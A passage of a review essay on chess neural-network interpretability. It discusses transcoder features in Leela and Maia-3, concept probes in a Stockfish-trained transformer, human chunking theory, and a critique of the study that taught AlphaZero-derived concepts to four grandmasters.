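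The results support a modest version of the claim, in which the network gathers evidence for several moves at once, mostly through separate features. This fits Cruz's finding that little information passes between two lines of play. "Reasoning" suggests more, such as following each move to its consequences and comparing them. Low overlap between the features for different moves cannot show that, because a network that recognised a separate pattern for each move would also have low overlap.

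### Features that belong to a square

All this tracing depends on knowing where on the board a feature is active. That was impossible in some earlier chess transformers because their tokens weren't squares. Some used moves as tokens, while in Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, each token is a pattern covering the whole board. Monroe and colleagues avoided this problem in Chessformer by using the squares as tokens.

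Their geometric attention bias also separates two kinds of information. To compute the bias, the network compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses it to mix a set of learned 64-by-64 templates. Monroe and colleagues measured the bias and the ordinary attention scores in Maia-3, their own model of human play, on 30,000 positions:

| Average correlation | Geometric bias | Ordinary attention scores |
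|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mainly on which square is receiving information, while the ordinary attention scores depend mainly on the position and direct most squares to the same important pieces. Researchers can therefore often tell whether one square attends to another because of the board's geometry or because of the piece on it.

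Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3 and published descriptions of 38 features, taken in order rather than picked for clarity. Many respond to specific patterns, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or a square where a pawn could advance to attack a bishop. Six are described as "not interpretable" and another as only partly interpretable. A few mix unrelated patterns, including one that responds to either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn. This sample is fairer than a hand-picked one, but it comes from layers that already looked the most readable. Monroe and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not trace any moves.

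### How complete could a trace be?

Deeper features may be harder to describe even when the replacements are nearly perfect. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders on a small network that predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6-by-6 board. Simple rules described 58.1% of the features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in the sixth and last. Poor reconstruction was not the cause, since using the transcoders barely changed the network's accuracy. A pathway is hard to follow if most of its later steps have no clear meaning, and Leela's network has more layers and plays a harder game.

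Zhang also found that requiring a fixed number of active features made the features harder to interpret, because simple positions activated unnecessary ones. Lin and colleagues fix the number at 30 per square, so their method could have produced some of their unclear features.

Sparse features affect moves beyond a few chosen examples. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested them in Maia-2 on positions where the network predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. With the network set to its weakest skill level, amplifying features related to a relevant concept, such as a threat to a piece, raised the rate at which it chose the best move from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. This supports using such features as parts of an explanation, although the paper did not trace how the features interact.

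Lin and colleagues show that removing certain features changes Leela's move, but not that the 200 they kept are enough to produce it. The most direct test would be to keep only the features in a pathway, remove the others and see whether the network still chose the same move. They do not report such a test.

### Is there anything similar for Stockfish?

No one appears to have published such a trace for Stockfish's NNUE. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson trained probes and compared scores, but did not follow a calculation through the layers. Hobbyists have looked directly at the parameters of such networks. In the 2024 forum thread *Visualization of a NNUE*, shawn plotted how strongly a bishop on each square affects each of 1,024 neurons in one of them. An earlier version of the plotting program could also show a whole position, but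 shawn had removed that option because of "underwhelming results".

Stockfish's network should be easier to trace in some ways. It has no attention, and its first layer only adds up columns of numbers, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each piece contributes to each sum. Superposition could still make those sums hard to interpret. Even a complete trace would explain only the score of one position. Stockfish chooses its move by comparing the scores of millions of positions, so explaining the move would also require a record of the search.

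## How far do the networks' intuitions match those of human players?

Strong chess players often find a good move within seconds, before calculating much. Psychologists attribute most of this intuition to players recognizing groups of pieces similar to ones they have seen many times and remembering what tends to work. A network's policy output plays a similar role because it ranks every legal move in a single pass. But a network can choose the same moves as a person without relying on the same patterns.

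### Chunks and quick recognition

Later research builds on a 1946 study in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters and weaker experts mentioned similar numbers of moves, but the grandmasters found better ones and found them sooner. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Critics object to his small sample, his statistics and his choice of participants, according to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*.

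After a brief look at a position from a real game, a master can put 20 or more pieces back on the right squares. Chase and Simon (1973) reported that masters did no better than weaker players when the pieces stood on random squares, so a better general memory could not be the reason. They proposed that everyone can hold about five items in short-term memory, and that a master's items are chunks, or familiar groups of pieces. A master could then remember 20 pieces as five chunks averaging four pieces each. A castled king with its rook and three pawns, for example, could be one chunk for a master and five separate pieces for a beginner. In this theory, some chunks also bring to mind the kinds of moves likely to be good, which would explain how masters can think of a move so quickly.

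Later work corrected the result for random boards. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined results from 903 people in chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise still correlated with recall of random material at 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for missing studies with weak results. They attribute this to a few familiar groups that turn up by chance even on a scrambled board, which experts are more likely to notice. *Expert Chess Memory* revisited the 1973 experiment and found that masters used substantially larger chunks than the original master had. It also added templates, which are larger structures in long-term memory, to the theory.

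The size of a chunk depends partly on how researchers define it. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not describe how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two attempts. Among the rated players, those with higher ratings tended to have a larger maximum chunk size. But one participant's six-piece chunk became three chunks under the older method, which starts a new chunk after a two-second pause. Psychologists also disagree about whether a chunk is tied to particular squares or can represent a more abstract relation between pieces.

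### Strategic ideas in a transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human strategic ideas in the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations. They took examples of six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. They also collected 240 positions from Chess960 (Fischer random chess), 40 for each concept, and players rated above 2200 labelled them. Chess960 makes memorised openings useless, but ideas such as a knight outpost still apply.

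They trained three kinds of probe on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. One of them, the concept vector, is a direction v that minimises this quantity:

λ Σ|v| + average of max(0, v · r⁻ − v · r⁺)

Here r⁺ is the list of activations for a position with the concept, and r⁻ is the list for a position without it. The second term is zero when the position with the concept has the higher reading. The other two probes were logistic regression, which is also linear, and a small neural network. The table shows how the probes that Lomasov and colleagues trained on standard chess performed on each kind of position.

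| Concept | Standard chess (concept vector) | Chess960 (concept vector) | Drop in points (concept vector) | Drop in points (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 | 9.5 |
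| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 | 9.3 |

Accuracy fell for every concept and every probe. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the published accuracies fell by only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, or 2% to 15% of their original values. The Chess960 set is also small. If a test used 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it, the margin of error around an accuracy of 75% would be almost 10 points. Some real decline is still likely because accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, although the comparisons share many positions.

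Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. But people depend on familiar positions too. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports experiments in which players who specialise in particular openings did better at recall and problem solving in positions from those openings than in others, by about one standard deviation of skill. Outside familiar openings, a grandmaster would play at the level of a master. The chunking theory predicts such a loss, so a drop in Chess960 is not a sign that the network's knowledge differs from a human player's.

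### Do the deeper layers become "alien"?

The probes' accuracy also fell with depth. In layers 2 and 5, the linear probes were right about 70% to 85% of the time on standard chess. By layer 15, they were typically right 50% to 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the layers responsible for the network's strength shift towards "alien" representations.

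A probe can fail for more ordinary reasons. It may miss information that a layer has compressed, as linear probes did in the autoencoder that rebuilt chess positions. It may also read the wrong part of the network. For each legal move, this network processes a list of 79 tokens and uses the last one to evaluate the move. Both linear probes read only that token. By layer 15, its activations may contain little beyond an estimate of the move's quality. Information about a knight outpost could remain on other tokens or have already contributed to the estimate.

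The neural probe, which reads all 79 tokens, also became less accurate with depth. But it was a poor probe overall, scoring 57% to 67% on standard chess, compared with 71% to 82% for logistic regression. It could have nearly matched logistic regression by using only the last token, so its training evidently did not find the best solution, perhaps because there were too few examples. Its failure in the deeper layers is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

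High probe accuracy in the early layers is also poor evidence that those layers work like a human player. They still contain a copy of the board, and the probe itself might compute a simple concept from it. The AlphaZero study controlled for this by also probing the raw input and an untrained network, but Lomasov and colleagues do not report these controls.

Leela's network does not show the same progression from human concepts to unfamiliar ones. Sandmann and colleagues found that its preferences for Stockfish's concepts are steadier in the later layers than in the early ones. This shows that human concepts can still describe what late layers do, although those layers may still be harder to read. To support the stronger claim about Ruoss's network, researchers would need to probe the tokens for the relevant squares and test whether removing a concept from the late layers leaves the chosen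 moves unchanged.

### Networks trained to imitate people

The Maia networks learn to predict what a person of a given rating will play, including mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024) compares one of them with two engines on 106,740 positions from human games. The table shows how often each chose the move the person played.

| Rating of the human players | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela, strongest version tested | Maia-2 |
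|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

Its successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves in a different test by Monroe and colleagues, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The test uses 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. It leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. Giving the network up to seven previous positions as well as the current one substantially improved its predictions. People's moves evidently depend on the course of the game as well as the current position.

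A match rate of 57.1% can understate or overstate how closely the network's intuition resembles that of human players. If six out of ten players would choose one move and the other four another, even a perfect predictor would be right only 60% of the time. The same player may also choose differently when the position comes up again. Some matches, such as obvious recaptures, are easy to achieve and reveal little about shared intuition.

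Allie, another network in the same test, matched 55.7% of human moves in a single pass and 55.9% with search. The small gain fits the idea that people choose most blitz moves by recognition. This evidence is indirect, since a network might represent future moves within a single pass, and another kind of search might improve the predictions more.

### The same concepts at different skill levels

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies the probing methods from studies of superhuman networks to networks that emulate players of different strengths. It reports that human concepts can be read from these networks' activations, and that many become easier to read as the emulated skill rises. Simple concepts are clearest in early layers, while complex ones emerge later. This contrasts with the decline in Ruoss's network and suggests that some human concepts can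 become easier to find with depth.

Probes on Maia-2 recovered Stockfish's overall score and its values for the pieces more accurately as the model's skill setting increased. They detected whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen about equally well at every setting.

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts about the board at each of Maia-2's 11 skill settings. Of these, 128 concern whether attackers outnumber defenders on a particular square, and the rest include forks, pins and open files. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and a concept's accuracy typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points between settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked almost as well at the others. Perhaps the skill setting affects how Maia-2 evaluates a position much more than which facts about the board it represents.

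Maia-2 can therefore reproduce a weak player's blunder while its activations represent the threat that the player overlooked. To test whether the network could use this information, Jiao and colleagues reused the positions from their steering experiment, in which a higher skill setting changes the network's move from a blunder to the best move. They retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In positions not used for training, the share of best moves in the lowest skill band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest skill setting, the share in the lowest band still reached 80.0%.

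These figures probably overstate how close the original network was to finding the right moves. For each concept, Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where the best move deals with that concept, so the new final layer could learn to respond to one kind of threat every time. On other concepts, these layers did worse than the original network in all but the lowest skill band. Still, the new layers could not have chosen such good moves without information already in the activations.

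Human beginners may also fail to use what they know, for example by leaving a rook undefended when they would notice the danger if asked. But according to the chunking theory, weaker players have fewer and smaller patterns in memory. Maia-2 keeps nearly all the measured information at its lowest skill setting but uses less of it. A network can therefore make the same mistake as a beginner for a different reason.

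### What changes as the rating rises

Litman removed Maia-3's attention heads one at a time and found that the model relies on deeper heads when set to a higher rating. The test used 500 forks of a king and queen from Lichess games for each of four pieces, and the average depth of the heads involved rose with every 100-point increase in rating. For knight forks, a head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 grew four to eight times, reaching 30% of the total effect between them at 2500. The head in layer 5 follows the geometry of knight moves and seems to connect a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could fork it.

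Rising confidence in a move cannot explain the shift, because it also occurs for blunders, which become less probable as the rating goes up.

Litman points out that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The comparison is loose because a layer in a network does not correspond to a move on the board. If the shift reflected longer look-ahead, it should be larger for longer mates. The shift exceeded that of the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three. These differences are too similar to show any effect of mate length.

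The role of familiar patterns may be a better comparison. *Fork around and find out part 2*, an earlier post by Litman, reports that the smallest Maia-3 network mostly assembles knight forks from two parts, a check and an attack on the queen. In later experiments on a larger Maia-3 network, the shift was 0.86 layers for the complete fork, 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the queen attack alone. The fork's shift is larger than the sum of the other two (0.74), which is consistent with some computation specific to the combination, although adding shifts is not a direct test of this. Psychologists similarly ask whether experts recognise whole positions or build them from smaller chunks. Experts keep an advantage on random boards, which suggests that smaller patterns explain at least part of their skill.

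### Why human and machine concepts overlap

Networks may appear to share concepts with people because the game rewards the same ideas, because the networks learned from human data, or because researchers looked only for human concepts. All three explanations can be true, but they apply to different evidence.

AlphaZero's self-taught concepts are the best evidence that chess itself makes ideas such as material and king safety useful. Stockfish and Leela also match the moves of stronger human players more often than those of weaker ones, as expected if skilled players and engines converge on good moves. But a stronger engine does not always match human moves better. *Maia-2* includes three versions of Leela, labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200, which on average all matched human moves between 43.6% and 44.5% of the time. Networks can also learn a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form, as Stockfish's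 NNUE did with king safety.

Human data explains shared mistakes better than the rules of chess do, because the rules give a network no reason to make the same blunder as a player rated 1200. Maia-2 predicts human moves about nine percentage points more often than Leela does, which is a rough estimate of what training on human choices adds. Finding a concept in a network trained on human moves cannot show that chess naturally leads to it, because the players the network copied already used it. People also partly influenced Ruoss's network, because it was trained on Stockfish's evaluations, which partly derive from Stockfish's old hand-written formula.

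The concern that researchers looked only for human concepts applies to every probe study, whatever the network learned from. Finding every concept on a researcher's list would show that the network's judgement overlaps with human concepts, but not how much of it lies outside them. Stockfish's NNUE gives a better indication, because the old hand-written terms left about half of the variation in the scores unexplained. Some of this unexplained variation may come from familiar concepts combined in more complicated ways, so it does not measure how much of the network is foreign to human players.

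Searching for features without labels reduces this bias. Monroe and colleagues found that many of Maia-3's features matched forks or pins, although they had not told their method to look for them. Maia-3 learned from human games, so copying could explain those matches. Leela learned through self-play, so the features that Lin and colleagues found in it, such as those for threats and possible checks, are better evidence of real overlap. However, people still had to choose the descriptions, and several fitted only part of the data.

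The evidence that networks share human intuitions is strongest for material and simple tactical relations, which appear in self-taught networks and sometimes have a tested effect on their moves. It is weaker for strategic ideas such as centre control, where the evidence from Ruoss's network comes only from probes. Networks can also weigh familiar facts differently from people, and even a network that imitates human moves can reach them in another way. Researchers could test for a deeper match by giving people and networks the same unfamiliar positions and changing one piece at a time. If both relied on the same patterns, the same small changes should mislead them.

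## Can people learn chess ideas taken from inside an engine?

Chess players already learn from engines, mostly by asking for evaluations and studying games. After AlphaZero's games appeared, chess masters pointed out how often it pushed its rook's pawn to h6 to restrict a castled king (Press and Golubev, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026). But people who study an engine this way mainly notice ideas they already have words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for ideas in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first described in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

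### A concept as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant, whether or not anyone has named or defined it. They represent a concept as a direction v in a layer's activations, with one weight for each activation. As with a linear probe, the concept's score for a position with activations z is v · z.

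For a known concept, they can collect positions where it is present and solve this problem:

minimise Σ|v| such that v · z ≥ 0 for every one of those positions

Minimising Σ|v| keeps the direction sparse, like the probes in the earlier AlphaZero study. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Schut and colleagues used known concepts only to check the method. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess post about the preprint, these included piece types, Stockfish's hand-written terms, themes from the Strategic Test Suite and openings. The researchers report that the method found good directions from little data, although some known concepts gave weak results in the preprint. Researchers can use labels to detect a weak result for a known concept, but they have none for an unknown idea.

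### Finding a direction from a plan

To find unknown ideas, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search. It prefers one line of play and rejects others, and they assume that some idea motivates the preferred line. The reading for that idea should then be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one:

minimise Σ|v| such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between the two could be arbitrary.

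Setting every weight to zero would satisfy these inequalities, so a solver needs a margin to find useful weights. Suppose a layer has three activations, the lines are two moves long, and the preferred line's reading must be higher by at least 1.

| Position | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 0, −2) |
| After the second move | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

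The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). It gives readings of 1.5 and 2 along the preferred line and 0.5 and 1 along the rejected one. With only the first row, v = (0, 0, −0.5) would have worked equally well, but it fails on the second row, where the third activation is the same in both lines.

Schut and colleagues got more inequalities by also comparing the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off from it a move or more later. But one of the layers they used has 16,384 activations, so the solver probably had far more weights to choose than inequalities to satisfy. If so, it could find a direction for almost any pair of lines, even when no general idea explained why the search preferred one of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates were already known concepts or applied to only one position, so they filtered the candidates in two ways.

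### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept from examples. For each candidate direction, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions, called prototypes, where the same inequalities hold. For the weaker network, they used the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

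A weak network will improve when trained on almost anything from a strong one, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. In the published examples, students learned a concept faster from its own prototypes than from the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on that concept as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

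However, even on random positions, the students taught with prototypes improved more than those taught with random positions. The prototypes were apparently better training material in general, so some of what the students learned was not specific to the concept.

### New compared with human games

To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues chose starting positions from AlphaZero's games where the final network and a version 75 Elo weaker preferred different moves. Any idea behind the final network's move was therefore likely to have been learned late in training.

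They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from grandmaster games. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmaster games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. They searched for concepts in these two layers.

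The second filter gives each remaining direction a novelty score:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are basis directions calculated from human games, the a's are an equal number from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that rebuild v most accurately. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. They do not give the total number.

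A positive score is weak evidence that an idea is new to people. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so directions calculated from those games would probably reconstruct them somewhat better even if people already knew the ideas. The score also depends on which positions arise in human games, and grandmasters may understand ideas that they rarely get to play. Asking strong players whether they recognise the idea would be a stricter test, but this is difficult when the method produces no description of it.

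### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess post. The journal article does not name them, but states that all four hold or have held world championship titles. Kramnik had analysed AlphaZero's games for the earlier study, so at least one participant already knew its style well.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The study had three phases:

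1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, without being told which puzzles belonged together.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved four new puzzles for each concept.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The article reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total counts the first set twice, so each player saw only 24 to 32 different positions.

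| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. A rise from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 would be 9 points, but the preprint gives a final score of 44%, which fits 7 of 16. If 16 is right, the players' combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

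The players generally liked the ideas. They called them "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". They also found the puzzles hard. One said it was difficult to understand what to do, and another said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the puzzles from the first phase, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, then retreats to e3 after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. This leads to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black has made an extra pawn move. The idea is that this free move harms Black.

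The main line shows why. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering the g7 bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and the pawn captured earlier. White is better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

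Provoking a weak pawn move is a familiar idea in chess, but Schut and colleagues argue that combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice is new. The Lichess post suggests that the grandmaster could not calculate as well as AlphaZero, which would explain the mistake more simply than a new concept does. Strong players often see a familiar idea in the position but miss a critical move several turns later or misjudge the alternatives. Here a player could know all about provoking h6 and still choose e3, because the queen sacrifice comes four moves later.

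A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2 and, in one continuation, later sacrifices the b-pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe both solutions as quiet moves that improve the pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice, but they admit that the exact connection is unclear. They also built a graph of how the concept relates to known ones. The graph linked it to White's space advantage and to recaptures, which are too broad to help a player decide when to put a bishop on g5.

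The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two of the four afterwards. The player may have grasped something the researchers could not put into words, as often happens when people learn from examples. But without a description of the concept, it is hard to check whether the two correct answers came from learning it.

### A general idea, or a taste for strange moves?

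All four players improved, but four players are too few to establish by how much. If each were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. That standard error appears too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32. At that minimum, the gain would still pass the usual significance test, but it would be about 2.7 standard errors instead of 7.

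Even a more precise result would not show what caused the gain, because the study had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so practice with this unusual kind of puzzle could account for part of the gain. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

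The players may also have learned what kind of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero rejects the natural move, a grandmaster has good reason to consider strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming could explain some of the improvement, but argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is reasonable for their own games, but players in this study had just learned that the natural moves they chose were usually wrong. The player who began with no correct answers had the most reason to change approach and improved the most.

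Schut and colleagues' own account of AlphaZero's style makes this explanation more plausible. They suggest that AlphaZero gives material less weight than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player could adopt both habits without learning any of the 13 concepts, and these habits would help with many of the puzzles.

Such a general change could still be valuable. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. But a general change would not show that a person had learned a concept from a direction found in AlphaZero's activations. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) therefore goes too far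 when it cites the grandmaster study as a case of players applying concepts extracted from an AI system.

Schut and colleagues had already used a suitable control with their student networks. In a human version, half the players would study the prototypes of one concept and the other half random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same number of surprising moves. Both groups would take the same test. Because each grandmaster worked on different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each player on concepts taught only to another. If scores had risen just as much on those, the players would have learned something more general.

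Another option, proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), is to test directly whether someone has learned the concept. The learner predicts whether a given machine concept is present in new positions, and the researcher compares those predictions with the machine's classifications. Someone who had only become more willing to play odd moves should be no better than before at telling concepts apart.

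### Has anyone repeated the study?

No replication appears to have been published by late 2026. Outside researchers do not have access to AlphaZero, although they could apply the method to Leela. Repeating the part of the study with human players would be easier because the journal article's supplement includes all the puzzles, though it omits the individual players' answers for privacy reasons.

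Other recent studies teach or explain chess with better comparisons, but the ideas they use don't come from inside an engine. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught forks and pins to three groups of learners. One group received no explanations, one received placebo explanations with no useful content, and one received explanations they could act on. All three saw the same puzzles in the same order. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had people solve 30 puzzles, ten each with no strategic advice, advice written by a person, and advice from a language model. The puzzles rotated between these conditions across groups of participants, so differences in difficulty could not favour one kind of advice. A study of AlphaZero's concepts could use either design.

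Press and Golubev find chess motifs without using the network's activations. They ask a language model to propose motifs as short programs that return true or false for any position, and keep those that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, they select motifs that separate the positions it leads to from those after a weaker move. They then test these motifs on 24 new positions. Eight of these positions come after the better move and a later mistake that loses the advantage, and are used to identify motifs that only describe where the pieces stand.

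The best language model scored 3.1% on average when simply asked for motifs and 29.6% with this method. Press and Golubev also tested an approach that does look inside an engine. It probes Leela's network for 21 known concepts and passes the five most relevant to a language model, which writes a commentary. This approach scored 5.1%. The comparison favours explicit rules, because the researchers first had to translate each commentary into a program. It also tests known concepts rather than discovered ones.

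Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the new method with the model's unaided ones and preferred the new ones in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the overall preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev did not test whether the players found better moves after reading the explanations. A program can check exactly when each of their motifs applies, which would help in a teaching study. A researcher could teach one group of players a motif and show another group equally surprising moves that don't involve it, then test both groups on positions where the motif points to the right move and others where it doesn't apply.
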